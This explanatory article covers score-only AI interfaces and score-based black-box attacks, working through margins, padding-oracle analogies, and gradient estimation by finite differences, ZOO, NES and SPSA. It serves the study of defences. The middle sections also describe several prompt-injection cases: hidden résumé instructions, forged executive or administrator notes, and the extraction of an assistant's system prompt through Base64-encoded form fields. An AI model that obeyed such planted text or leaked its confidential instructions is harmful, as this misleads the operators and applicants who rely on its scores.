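# Score-Only Model Interfaces and Score-Based Black-Box Attacks

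## What is a score-only interface, and what counts as an attack on it?

A score-only interface lets a user submit an input to an AI model and receive only numbers in return. The input may be an email, a photograph, a program file or an essay, and the number may be a probability, a confidence or a grade. Companies use such systems to sort mail, block malicious files and moderate comments, so some users will always want a different score. Such a user can submit an input, read the score, change the input slightly and submit it again. Researchers call this a score-based attack, and they have studied it mostly on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. How much protection an operator gains by returning only a number depends first on what the number reveals.

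### Levels of access

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself. They can read its parameters, which are the values learned in training, and compute its gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each input value changes. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the term more broadly, as an attack with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Few real attackers know this much, but assuming they do lets a developer test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and uses the same interface as ordinary users.

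NIST divides black-box attacks that query the model into score-based attacks, where the attacker receives confidence scores, and decision-based attacks, where the attacker receives only the final label. Score-based attacks typically need fewer queries and succeed more often, according to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026). In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) also distinguish services that return a score for every class from services that return scores for only the top few. They consider the second kind more likely in commercial use. Google's Cloud Vision service has tens of thousands of possible labels, and hardly any customer would want a score for each. Yet only one attack in the survey was explicitly designed for top-few access, so much of the published evidence comes from attacks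 that receive more scores than a real service may return.

Some services fall between these levels. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) considers one that returns the top few labels in order but without scores. An attacker can still see when the target label moves up the list.

OpenAI's moderation service for detecting harmful content is close to the level where the user sees every score. For each text or image, it returns a confidence between 0 and 1 in each of thirteen categories, such as harassment or graphic violence, and a yes-or-no flag. The categories overlap, so the scores need not add up to one. The service is free, which matters to anyone planning to send it many inputs. Perspective API, another well-known scorer, rates online comments for toxicity but will stop working after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and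 Transition Period*.

Malware scanners return several kinds of numbers. VirusTotal, a website that checks submitted files with many antivirus programs, counts how many reports class a file as malicious. For files it runs in a sandbox (a closed environment for watching what a program does), it also gives a verdict with a confidence from 0 to 100.

Spam filters often reduce their result to a single rounded score. Microsoft's *Spam confidence level (SCL) in EOP* describes a filter that computes a spam score and converts it to a level. Levels 0 and 1 mean that the message is not spam, 5 and 6 mean spam, and 7 to 9 mean spam with high confidence. A level of −1 marks a message that skipped the filter. The filter itself never assigns 2, 3 or 4 and does not usually assign 7, so filtered messages usually get one of six levels. According to Microsoft's *Anti-spam message headers in cloud organizations*,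 the level goes into the message header, a block of technical information that most mail programs hide. The sender does not normally see the level, but a spammer with a mailbox on the same service could send test messages there and read it in the header.

A large language model can also have a score-only interface. An LLM judge is a language model that grades or compares texts, for example by giving an essay a mark from 1 to 9. The model can write any text, but its interface is score-only if the operator passes on only the mark and withholds any written reasons.

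The least informative reply is a label alone, such as "spam" or "not spam". A user who sees scores can nearly always work out the label too, so an attacker rarely loses information when an interface returns scores instead of labels.

### Adversarial examples and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within set limits, so that the model gives a wrong answer. The limits are needed because swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog also changes a classifier's answer, but the new answer is correct. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) defines the condition formally for inputs that the model originally classifies correctly. Let x₀ be the original input, f(x₀) the label that the model gives it, and ε the perturbation budget, which is the largest change the attacker may make. A new input x is an adversarial example if its distance from x₀ is at most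 ε and f(x) differs from f(x₀). Because the original label is correct, any change of label is an error if ε is small enough that the picture still shows the same thing.

Distance can be measured in several ways. Suppose a picture has three brightness values, and the attacker raises one by 3, lowers another by 4 and leaves the third unchanged.

- The l-infinity size of this change is 4, the largest change to any single value. A limit of this type allows a faint alteration across the whole picture.
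- The l2 size is 5, the square root of 3² + 4², which is the ordinary straight-line distance. Here a few values can move a long way if the others hardly move.
- The l0 size is 2, the number of values that changed at all. The attacker may alter those values as much as they like.

Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, describe l-infinity and l2 as the most common choices.

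None of these distances carries over easily to text or software. NIST points out that text is made of discrete pieces and that the altered version has to preserve the original's meaning. A malicious program must still work after the attacker modifies it. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), an attack that modifies Windows programs receives only the detector's confidence that the file is malware, and it may enlarge the file by at most 5%. For an essay submitted to an LLM judge, a researcher might limit the number of added words.

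The query budget is the number of times the attacker may submit an input and read the output. Suya and colleagues note that it can be low in practice because the service may cap the rate of requests or charge for them, and a long run of similar inputs may raise suspicion. But an attacker can query without limit if the model runs on their own machine inside a secure enclave, a protected area of the processor that hides the parameters. Budgets in research vary accordingly. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, while Suya and colleagues allowed 100,000 in one experiment.

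That experiment concerned targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. For example, the attacker might want a face-recognition system to identify a stranger's photograph as a named employee. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do. The two kinds of attack are the same when a model has only two classes, because there is only one wrong answer. For instance, a spam filter that misclassifies a spam message can only label it legitimate.

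The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal within both budgets. This rate also depends on the target's settings. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* reports the share of malware samples that escape detection at three detector settings, with false alarms on 0.5%, 1% or 2% of harmless files. A detector that tolerates more false alarms is harder to evade, so the same attack on the same detector has three success rates. Comparing rates across papers is risky unless the budgets and settings match.

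Attackers outside the laboratory sometimes use simpler methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation methods.

### Logits, softmax and the margin

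Before it gives an answer, a classifier computes a raw value for every class. These values are the logits, and they can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. For logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class i is

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

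The probabilities add up to one and have the same order as the logits. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The differences between logits can still be calculated from the probabilities, because ln(p_i / p_j) = z_i − z_j. Returning exact probabilities therefore reveals almost as much as returning the logits.

What a score-based attacker usually follows is the margin, the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class:

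L(x) = f_y(x) − max f_t(x), taken over all classes t other than y.

Here y is the original class and f_y(x) is the model's score for it. The model predicts y until the margin falls below zero. In the standard attack that Fu and colleagues describe, the attacker alters the input, queries the model, and keeps the alteration only if the margin has fallen. The attacker repeats these steps until the margin drops below zero or the query budget runs out. More refined attacks use the scores to estimate the gradient.

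Suppose a classifier with the classes cat, dog and fox receives a photograph of a cat. The figures here are invented, and the fox logit stays at zero to keep the arithmetic short. For the original photograph, raising e to the cat, dog and fox logits gives about 7.03, 1.99 and 1. These add up to 10.02, so the probability of "cat" is 7.03 / 10.02, or 0.70.

| Picture submitted | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Probabilities (cat, dog, fox) | Margin | Label |
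|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.95, 0.69, 0 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50 | cat |
| With change A | 1.70, 1.25, 0 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.20 | cat |
| With changes A and B | 1.39, 0.51, 0 | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.35 | cat |
| With changes A and C | 1.44, 1.57, 0 | 0.42, 0.48, 0.10 | −0.06 | dog |

Change A lowers the margin from 0.50 to 0.20, so the attacker keeps it. Adding B raises the margin to 0.35, so the attacker drops B and tries C, which takes the margin below zero. If the total change is within the perturbation budget, the attack has succeeded in four queries. A service that returned only labels would have returned cat, cat, cat, dog, and the attacker could not have known from those labels that A helped and B did not.

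For a targeted attack, the quantity to reduce in Zheng and colleagues' formulation is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the class the attacker wants. An attacker who wanted "fox" would have started at 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 and would be at 0.48 − 0.10 = 0.38 after the last query. The picture that succeeds as an untargeted attack is therefore still far from being classified as a fox.

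Many detectors return one score and compare it with a threshold. The distance between the score and the threshold then serves as the margin. If a file scores 0.93 and the detector raises an alarm at 0.80, the attacker must lower the score by more than 0.13 to avoid the alarm.

### What many small replies can add up to

Cryptography gives good reason to think that even a single number, or a single yes or no, can be dangerous to reveal. In an oracle attack, the attacker uses a system's small reaction as a sign of whether a guess was right, and keeps guessing until the answers together reveal a secret. The system is called the "oracle".

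The padding oracle attack is a standard case. Some encryption schemes work on blocks of 16 bytes and fill up the last block with extra bytes, called padding, in a prescribed pattern. Suppose a server decrypts every message it receives and replies only whether the padding was valid. An attacker who has intercepted an encrypted message can change one byte in the block before the one they want to read, send the result to the server and note the reply. One of the 256 possible values of that byte will produce valid padding, and the attacker can use it to calculate one byte of the hidden text. Repeating this for all 16 bytes takes at most about 4,096 queries (16 × 256), whereas guessing the whole block at once would mean choosing among roughly 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities. The attack can work even if the replies are unreliable, as long as they are right somewhat more often than chance.

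A score-based attacker works in a similar loop but learns more from each reply, since a score also shows how close an attempt came. Unlike the padding attack, which moves forward by one byte after a known number of tries, a search against a classifier can stall, and there may be no adversarial example within the perturbation budget.

Spam scores have already served as a kind of oracle. *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a vulnerability in an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint. An attacker could collect the scores that the filter wrote into email headers, use them to build a copy of the scoring model, and then use the copy to write emails that would score well. Outsiders could get the scores from bounce messages, the automatic replies to mail sent to addresses that do not exist.

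Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the problem as low in severity. The company pointed out that the copied score was an interim value that did not directly decide what the filter blocked, that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also ran a newer engine whose scoring changed in real time. It still advised customers to stop the bounce messages, and said they could remove the scores from the headers without making the filter less effective.

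## Does removing free text remove the attack surface?

Returning only a number prevents some serious attacks. An attacker who takes control of a language model that writes free text can make it give a user dangerous instructions, write a command that another program will run, or copy a confidential document into its reply. A model that can return only a grade from 0 to 100 cannot do any of this in a single reply. The operator does not have to recognise the attack, because a few lines of ordinary code can reject every reply that is not a whole number in the allowed range, whatever the input contains.

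### How much a number can carry

The restriction also slows information theft. A reply with N possible values carries at most log₂(N) bits. A grade from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so it carries at most log₂(101), or about 6.7 bits, and 1,000 grades carry at most about 6,700 bits. One grade can therefore encode any one of the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, including the space. At that rate, an attacker would need 1,000 queries to extract less than half a page of text.

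| Reply | Most bits per query | Most bits in 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 1,000 |
| Grade from 1 to 9 | 3.2 | 3,200 |
| Grade from 0 to 100 | 6.7 | 6,700 |
| Four probabilities with two decimals, adding up to one | 17.4 | 17,400 |
| 100 characters of text | 657 | 657,000 |

This limit protects long documents much better than short secrets. A 256-bit cryptographic key would fit into 39 grades. But to steal the key this way, an attacker would need a model that has it in its input and follows an instruction to encode it as grades. The attacker would also need to see the grades, and often cannot. A job applicant, for example, may never see the score that a screening program gives their résumé.

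The bit count measures only how much information leaves through the reply, not the damage a wrong reply can do. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and changing that bit may be enough to let a malicious file through.

### What constrained outputs protect

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that a language model processes, and the model follows them instead of its operator's. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that today's models can reliably resist this, so they look for system designs that stay safe even when an injection succeeds. Their rule is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action.

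One defense against malicious instructions in files is to restrict the replies of the model that reads them. Suppose an assistant has to find this month's invoices on a computer and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files and also sends the email, an attacker can plant instructions in a file that make the model send them other files. It is safer to have a separate model, with no access to tools, read each file and return only yes or no. The program collects the files marked yes, and another model writes and sends the email. An attacker can then only get a malicious file wrongly marked as an invoice, which they could also do with a fake invoice.

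The same design helps with résumé screening. When one model reads all the résumés together, an applicant can hide an instruction to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company. When a separate model scores each résumé and passes on only the score, that instruction cannot affect the other candidates. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that "malicious resumes can still boost their ranking". Discussing a related design, they point out that an applicant could get the same result by sending a particularly good-looking résumé.

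That comparison is reasonable for a ranking tool, where a person may still interview the candidate and check the claims. It is much less reassuring for a filter such as a malware detector, which exists to give bad scores to files that attackers have made. An attacker can evade the detector by changing only their own file's score.

A filter that outputs a single label can also fail because the label is too coarse. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a furniture shop's chatbot with a classifier that decides whether each message is about furniture. If a user puts a furniture question and a forbidden request in the same message, the classifier has to give both the same label and may let the whole message through.

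### When the number is the target

Job applicants already try to change such scores. Akdemir and Levy, in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, found instructions to AI systems in real résumés on the job site Indeed, where both work. The applicants had used tiny white text to hide the instructions from human recruiters. One instruction was to mark the candidate as extremely qualified.

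The two researchers then tested how well this works on a model that returns only labels. For each requirement of a job, the model had to return a whole number from 0 to 4, where 0 meant the résumé contained no evidence for it. The software forced every reply into this format. The researchers wrote ten manipulative texts with the help of another model and inserted each one three times into every résumé. They tested each text on five OpenAI models, with twelve prompt arrangements and two reply formats, for a total of 1,200 experiments. Each experiment used 50 pairs of a job and a résumé, with 485 requirements in total. They counted an attack as successful if the share of 0 labels fell by a statistically significant amount.

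| Model | Successful attacks, all prompts | With the worst prompt | With the best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 52.1% | 100% | 0% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 48.7% | 90% | 20% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 60% | 0% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9.6% | 40% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0.8% | 10% | 0% |

Some attacks succeeded completely. With no warning in its prompt, gpt-4.1 gave 132 of the 485 requirements a 0. After the researchers added text imitating a system override, it gave none of them a 0. The most successful text overall, which worked in 47% of experiments, claimed that the company's chief executive had personally approved the candidate. A plea on behalf of a charity for homeless children worked in 8%.

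The success rates are shares of experiments, so they do not measure how likely the trick is to work on one applicant's résumé. They also leave out some sizeable effects. In one experiment on gpt-4.1, the number of 0 labels fell from 137 to 96, but the attack counted as a failure because the significance test corrected for 1,200 comparisons.

The best prompt put the résumé in the user's message, marked it as untrusted, and warned the model that the candidate was trying to manipulate the evaluation. This stopped all ten texts on four of the five models. None of the texts was an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence, so an applicant who knew about it might do better. Surprisingly, also having the model return a yes-or-no field for whether the résumé contained a manipulation attempt helped with some prompts but not all. In one setting, the override text removed all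 of gpt-4.1's 0 labels without this field but only lowered the count from 134 to 110 with it.

These experiments restricted the output throughout, so they do not isolate the effect of the restriction. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) comes closer. It studies a language model that reads network activity logs to help security staff. Attackers write parts of these logs, such as the web addresses they request and the usernames they try. The researchers generated artificial logs, added injected text to the 120 malicious ones in each test, and asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify them, summarise them or recommend a response. One defence marked the log fields as untrusted data. A stronger version also forced the output into fixed labels or prewritten sentences.

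| Task | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Fields marked and output fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the log | 21% | 8% | 12% |
| Summarise the log | 38% | 31% | 16% |
| Recommend a response | 21% | 13% | 8% |

The figures are average success rates over four kinds of injected text. Fixing the output roughly halved successful attacks on summaries, where the model would otherwise have written prose. It did not help with classification, where the attacker wanted a wrong label and "benign" was one of the allowed answers. The strongest attack on classification was a forged note from a security administrator, which got 68% of malicious logs labelled benign when there was no defence. The rate fell to 15% with marked fields, but rose to 33% when the output was fixed as well. Pandey and Bhujang point out that the restriction applies only after the model has read the forged note. That explains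 why the restriction did not help, but not why the rate rose. The test used one small model and artificial logs, so it cannot show whether the rise would occur elsewhere.

A newer study, *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), includes models that cannot write free text. The researchers asked five systems to sort news articles into four topics. Three were general language models, and two were decision models, which their providers offer only for typed answers such as a choice between options. The researchers added a short note to each article claiming that editors had verified a particular wrong topic. In the larger of their two main tests, the three language models returned the attacker's topic for 30%, 31% and 65% of articles, and the decision models did so for 1% and 10%. A second version of the note also called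 the label certain and asked for full probability. It succeeded on every article with the language models, and on 75% and 16% of articles with the decision models.

The decision models did much worse against an attacker who could use the probabilities their interface returned to choose the attack text. Yao and colleagues combined handwritten phrases in different ways, queried each model's probabilities on 20 articles, and kept the text that raised the target topic's probability most. The resulting texts succeeded 95% and 78% of the time on other articles.

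Those probabilities are of limited use to the defender. An operator can send low-confidence answers to a human reviewer, with the threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary articles. In the larger test, across the three language models, this check missed 36% to 54% of successful attacks that used the first note and 95% to 100% of those that used the second, which claimed certainty. Rules telling the model to treat the article only as data worked much better when placed in the system message, the part of the prompt reserved for the developer's instructions. There, they cut the second note's success rate to between 1% and 3%. When the same rules were placed after the question, the rate on one model was still 33%.

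### Changing a score without giving instructions

An attacker can also change a score without giving the model any instructions. An early example comes from Perspective, the toxicity scorer built by Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw. In February 2017, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues typed insulting phrases into its public demonstration page, altered the rude words, and read the new scores (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*). Writing "idiiot" for "idiot" lowered one comment's score from 84% to 20%. A dot inside "stupid" lowered another's from 86% to 2%, though a reader would still understand both insults.

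Random misspellings worked less reliably, so the returned score helped the attacker choose. But a spelling that worked in one phrase often worked in others too, so an attacker could build a dictionary and then need few further queries. The system also made the opposite mistake, lowering the score only from 86% to 74% when "not" was added before "stupid", although the sentence was no longer an insult. The paper demonstrates the attack on nine phrases and does not measure how often such attacks succeed.

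Perspective has since added a model that reads text byte by byte instead of relying on a fixed vocabulary, which makes unusual spellings less of an obstacle. In *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022), Lees, Sorensen and colleagues tested it by replacing up to half of the characters with lookalikes, such as "@" for "a". The new model did better than the older Perspective model and two others at every replacement rate, but all four got worse as the rate rose. Jigsaw launched the new model in December 2021 for ten additional languages. English and the other existing languages stayed on their old models, although Jigsaw planned to move them later.

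*All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) describes attacks on Perspective that replace spaces with underscores or insert invisible characters into the most toxic word. Perspective returned no score for some of these texts, so the outcome would depend on what a website did with an unscored comment. Negation has also remained a problem, and *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) proposes ways to protect the service against attacks that exploit negation.

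The scores from 2017 do not show how Perspective behaves today. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers or a list of changes. They also cite evidence that it scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from the published documentation. In principle, a commenter could have avoided a high score by putting the insult after that point.

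### Outputs that the restriction misses

An operator may also restrict one output and overlook another. *Exploiting LLM Write Primitives*, by the security company Praetorian, describes a test of an assistant for administrative tasks. The assistant matched each request to a task on a fixed list, filled in the relevant form and replied with a prewritten sentence. Although it could not write its own chat messages, it could still put text into the form.

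The testers asked the assistant to add a user whose email address was the first paragraph of its conversation, encoded in Base64, which turns any text into letters, digits and a few symbols. The assistant gave its usual prewritten reply and placed part of its system prompt, the operator's confidential instructions, in the email field. The field held only about 100 characters, so the testers kept asking for the next piece until they had the whole prompt. Other forms leaked in the same way.

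The form fields accepted free text, so this was not a pure score-only system. If the assistant's only output had been a grade from 0 to 100, each piece would have taken about 100 queries instead of one. Praetorian recommends checking every field the model fills in, for example by accepting only valid email addresses. A score-only system needs a similar check on anything else the model can write to, including logs, database entries and error messages.

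### Three questions for the operator

Limiting the format of the reply does little to stop an attacker from changing the score, since the attacker's preferred answer is usually one of the allowed ones. This also applies to LLM judges, whose grades may decide which of several competing texts wins.

Reading secrets from a score is a separate problem from manipulating it. An applicant who hides white text in a résumé may change a score without seeing it, while someone who sees thousands of scores may learn a good deal without changing any decision. The secret may also be the model itself. In the Proofpoint case, attackers could build a copy of the spam filter from the scores it returned on many inputs, without using hidden instructions.

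Third, the effect of a wrong score depends on how it is used. Sometimes the system can limit the effect, for example by taking the median of many scores. Suppose a shop's software grades ten reviews of a toaster from 0 to 100. Nine get 20, and a manipulated one gets 100. The average rises to 28, but the median stays at 20. No such method helps when each input receives its own decision. If a security team's software labels an attack as benign, the team may respond too late or not at all, even if the model that chose the label has no access to any tools.

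Errors can also spread far beyond the original decision. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. They found 29 papers that used it to filter training data for language models and 61 that used it to evaluate such models. When other researchers rescored one set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49% and a ranking of 37 language models changed, although no one had attacked the system and it returned only numbers.

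## How can an attacker estimate a gradient from scores?

A white-box attacker can compute the gradient, which shows how to change each input value to reduce the margin. An attacker who sees only scores has to measure the gradient by changing the input slightly and observing how much the score changes. The number of queries this takes grows with the number of input values, from a handful for two values to an impractical number for a photograph. Researchers have therefore looked for attacks that need only a rough estimate of the gradient.

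### Finite differences

Suppose a model takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its margin follows the formula

L = 0.3 + 2(x₁ − 0.5) − (x₂ − 0.5).

The attacker doesn't know the formula. They start at (0.5, 0.5) and may change each input by at most 0.15.

| Query | x₁ | x₂ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.65 | −0.15 |

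Raising x₁ by 0.01 raised the margin by 0.02, so the slope for x₁ is 0.02 / 0.01 = 2. Raising x₂ by the same amount lowered the margin by 0.01, so the slope for x₂ is −1. The gradient is therefore (2, −1). To lower the margin, the attacker moves each input against the sign of its slope, lowering x₁ and raising x₂ by the full 0.15 each. The margin falls to −0.15, and the label changes on the fourth query.

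This is the method of finite differences. For a step of size δ in a direction v, the slope is approximately

(L(x + δv) − L(x)) / δ.

The margin in the example is linear, so a step of any size gives the exact slope. A real classifier's scores follow a curve, so a smaller step gives a more accurate slope until the change in the score is too small to distinguish from rounding error or noise.

Only the signs of the slopes mattered for the last query, because an l-infinity limit lets every input change by up to the same amount. Under an l2 limit, the attacker's best move would be to change x₁ twice as much as x₂, in proportion to the slopes.

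### Keeping the input within the budget

The slopes of a real classifier change as the picture changes, so attackers usually take many small steps and measure again after each one. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent, which comes from white-box attacks. A score-based attacker uses the same rule with an estimated gradient g. For an l-infinity limit it is

new x = Π(x − η · sign(g)),

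where η is the step size and Π is the projection, which replaces a picture outside the perturbation budget with the nearest one inside it. Any value that has moved more than ε from the original goes back to the limit. Under an l2 limit, the projection shrinks the whole change in proportion until it is short enough.

With steps of 0.08, the attacker in the example would first reach (0.42, 0.58), where the margin is 0.06. The next step would lead to (0.34, 0.66). Both inputs would be 0.16 from their starting values, so the projection would move them back to (0.35, 0.65), where the attack succeeds.

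### Why photographs are harder

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in total. Measuring one gradient in the same way would take 150,529 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. In 2018, the image-recognition company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries for its detector of indecent pictures, after the first 2,500, according to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. At that rate, a single gradient would have cost about $355.

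An attack can succeed even with a poor estimate of the gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested this on 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large photograph collection used with 1,000 classes. They kept the correct sign of the gradient for a random 20% of the values and chose the other signs at random. A random sign is right half the time, so about 60% of the signs were correct. A single step with ε = 0.05, a twentieth of the brightness range, still made the classifier mislabel more than 60% of the pictures.

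### ZOO: a few pixels at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built an early attack on this principle. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which means optimisation that uses only the values of a function and not its gradient. They measure each slope from both sides, with one query that raises the value by a small amount h and one that lowers it:

slope for input i ≈ (f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i)) / 2h.

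Here f is the quantity the attacker wants to reduce, and e_i stands for a change to input i alone. The two-sided version is more accurate but needs two queries per value. A full gradient for Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes 299 by 299 pixel images, would need 536,406 queries.

Chen and colleagues therefore measure only part of the gradient in each round. They pick 128 values, measure their slopes with 256 queries, and change those values together. For large pictures, they also search for a coarse pattern instead of changing each pixel separately. The pattern has 32 by 32 points in three colours, or 3,072 values, and the attacker enlarges it to the size of the picture before adding it. If the coarse pattern fails, the attacker can refine it to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128 points, and pick values more often from the regions that have already changed most.

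ZOO uses the logarithms of the class probabilities. A well-trained classifier may give one class 97% and another almost nothing, so real progress towards the second class barely changes the difference between their probabilities, but clearly changes the difference between their logarithms. This log-margin equals the difference between the logits. ZOO minimises the squared l2 size of the perturbation plus a multiple of the log-margin, so it looks for a small perturbation that still changes the label, without a fixed limit on its size.

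Chen and colleagues' attack did almost as well on small pictures as a leading white-box attack. They tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The untargeted version succeeded on all 200 pictures from each collection. The targeted version succeeded in 98.9% of 900 attempts on MNIST and 96.8% on CIFAR-10.

On Inception-v3, the untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9% of 150 pictures. Each attack could run for up to 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries. The average change to a picture was about three times as large as in the white-box attack, but Chen and colleagues still found it invisible to the eye.

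They tried a targeted attack on only one ImageNet picture, aiming to make the classifier label a bagel "grand piano". The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual refinement of the pattern, it had not succeeded after 20,000 rounds. The successful attack ended with a probability of about 0.6% for "grand piano", just above "bagel". An operator who ignored labels with such low confidence would have discarded the result.

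These tests ran on the researchers' own computers, where a picture can hold values precise enough for ZOO's test step of h = 0.0001. An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels, about 0.004 apart, so a step that small would disappear when the attacker saved the picture for upload.

### Random directions: NES and SPSA

An attacker can also change all the values at once in a random pattern. In the two-input example, suppose the attacker picks the direction (1, 1) and a step of 0.01. The margin is 0.31 when both inputs are raised and 0.29 when both are lowered, so the slope in this direction is 0.02 / 0.02 = 1. Multiplying the slope by the direction gives a first estimate of (1, 1), which has the wrong sign for x₂. The direction (1, −1) gives margins of 0.33 and 0.27, a slope of 3 and an estimate of (3, −3). The average of the two estimates is (2, −1), the true gradient.

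With n random directions u₁ to u_n, the general formula is

g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [L(x + σu_i) − L(x − σu_i)] · u_i.

The method uses 2n queries. The smoothing size σ sets how far the test pictures are from the current one. The two common versions differ in how they choose each part of u_i. Natural evolution strategies (NES) draws it from a normal distribution, while simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) uses only +1 and −1, as in the example.

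Random directions give high-variance estimates because each estimate of one input's slope also includes the slopes of all the other inputs, with random signs. In the example, the direction (1, 1) gave 2 − 1 = 1 for x₁, and (1, −1) gave 2 + 1 = 3. With 268,203 inputs, each estimate contains 268,202 unwanted terms. These terms cancel on average, but halving the typical error takes four times as many directions.

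If the number of directions n is much smaller than the number of inputs d, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(n/d). For 25 directions and 268,203 inputs, the cosine is about 0.01, so the estimate is almost at a right angle to the gradient. The attack can still work because each step goes slightly the right way. Over hundreds of steps, this progress adds up while much of the random error cancels.

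The formula estimates the gradient of a blurred version of the margin, averaged over nearby pictures, so a large smoothing size σ removes useful detail. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found that raising σ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES on ImageNet from 5.1% to 22.8%. They also derived an upper bound on the expected number of queries that grows with the cube of the number of inputs, d, so doubling d multiplies the bound by eight. This bound covers the worst case and is a poor guide to the number of queries a typical picture needs.

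In practice, NES needed far fewer queries than the bound might suggest. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* tested it on Inception-v3 with 1,000 images, each assigned a random target class. With ε = 0.05, σ = 0.001 and at most a million queries per image, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of them. The median was 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps of 50 queries each, which would have cost about $22 at Clarifai's price. The paper estimates that NES needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimation methods, but it does not compare NES with ZOO directly, because ZOO minimises an l2 distance and the NES attack had an l-infinity limit.

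SPSA was first used in this field to test defences. Some defences only hide a model's gradient and leave the model as easy to fool as before. For example, a system may compress every picture as a JPEG before classifying it, and an attacker cannot compute a gradient through the rounding in that step. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that an attacker can get around this using only scores. On ImageNet, the JPEG defence kept 15% accuracy against adversarial examples prepared on the undefended model. SPSA reduced this to zero without changing any pixel value by more than 2 of 255 brightness levels.

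The accuracy of PixelDefend, which uses a second model to clean up each picture, fell from 75% to about 10% on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 levels. The test used only 100 pictures because the method is slow. By contrast, a model trained on adversarial examples kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under a white-box attack, so its resistance did not come from a hidden gradient.

Uesato and colleagues also compared SPSA with NES and ZOO on 100 ImageNet images. The classifier was 75% accurate before the attacks, and each attack could take up to 300 steps. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after each attack.

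| Slope estimates per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

SPSA and NES performed almost equally, so the kind of random direction the attacker uses hardly matters. ZOO did much worse, but it ran without two features that Chen and colleagues had designed for large pictures, the coarse pattern and the preference for regions that had already changed.

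### Bandits: using what the attacker already knows

NES starts each estimate with no information about the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, when the queries are few and the input has many dimensions, NES is nearly equivalent to least squares, a standard statistical method for fitting unknown values to measurements. They also showed that least squares is, in a precise sense, the best estimator for someone who knows nothing about the gradient beforehand, so an attacker needs prior knowledge to do better.

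Two patterns can easily help an attacker estimate the gradient. First, gradients change slowly during an attack. Along the path of an NES attack, two successive gradients typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Second, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values, just as they tend to have similar colours.

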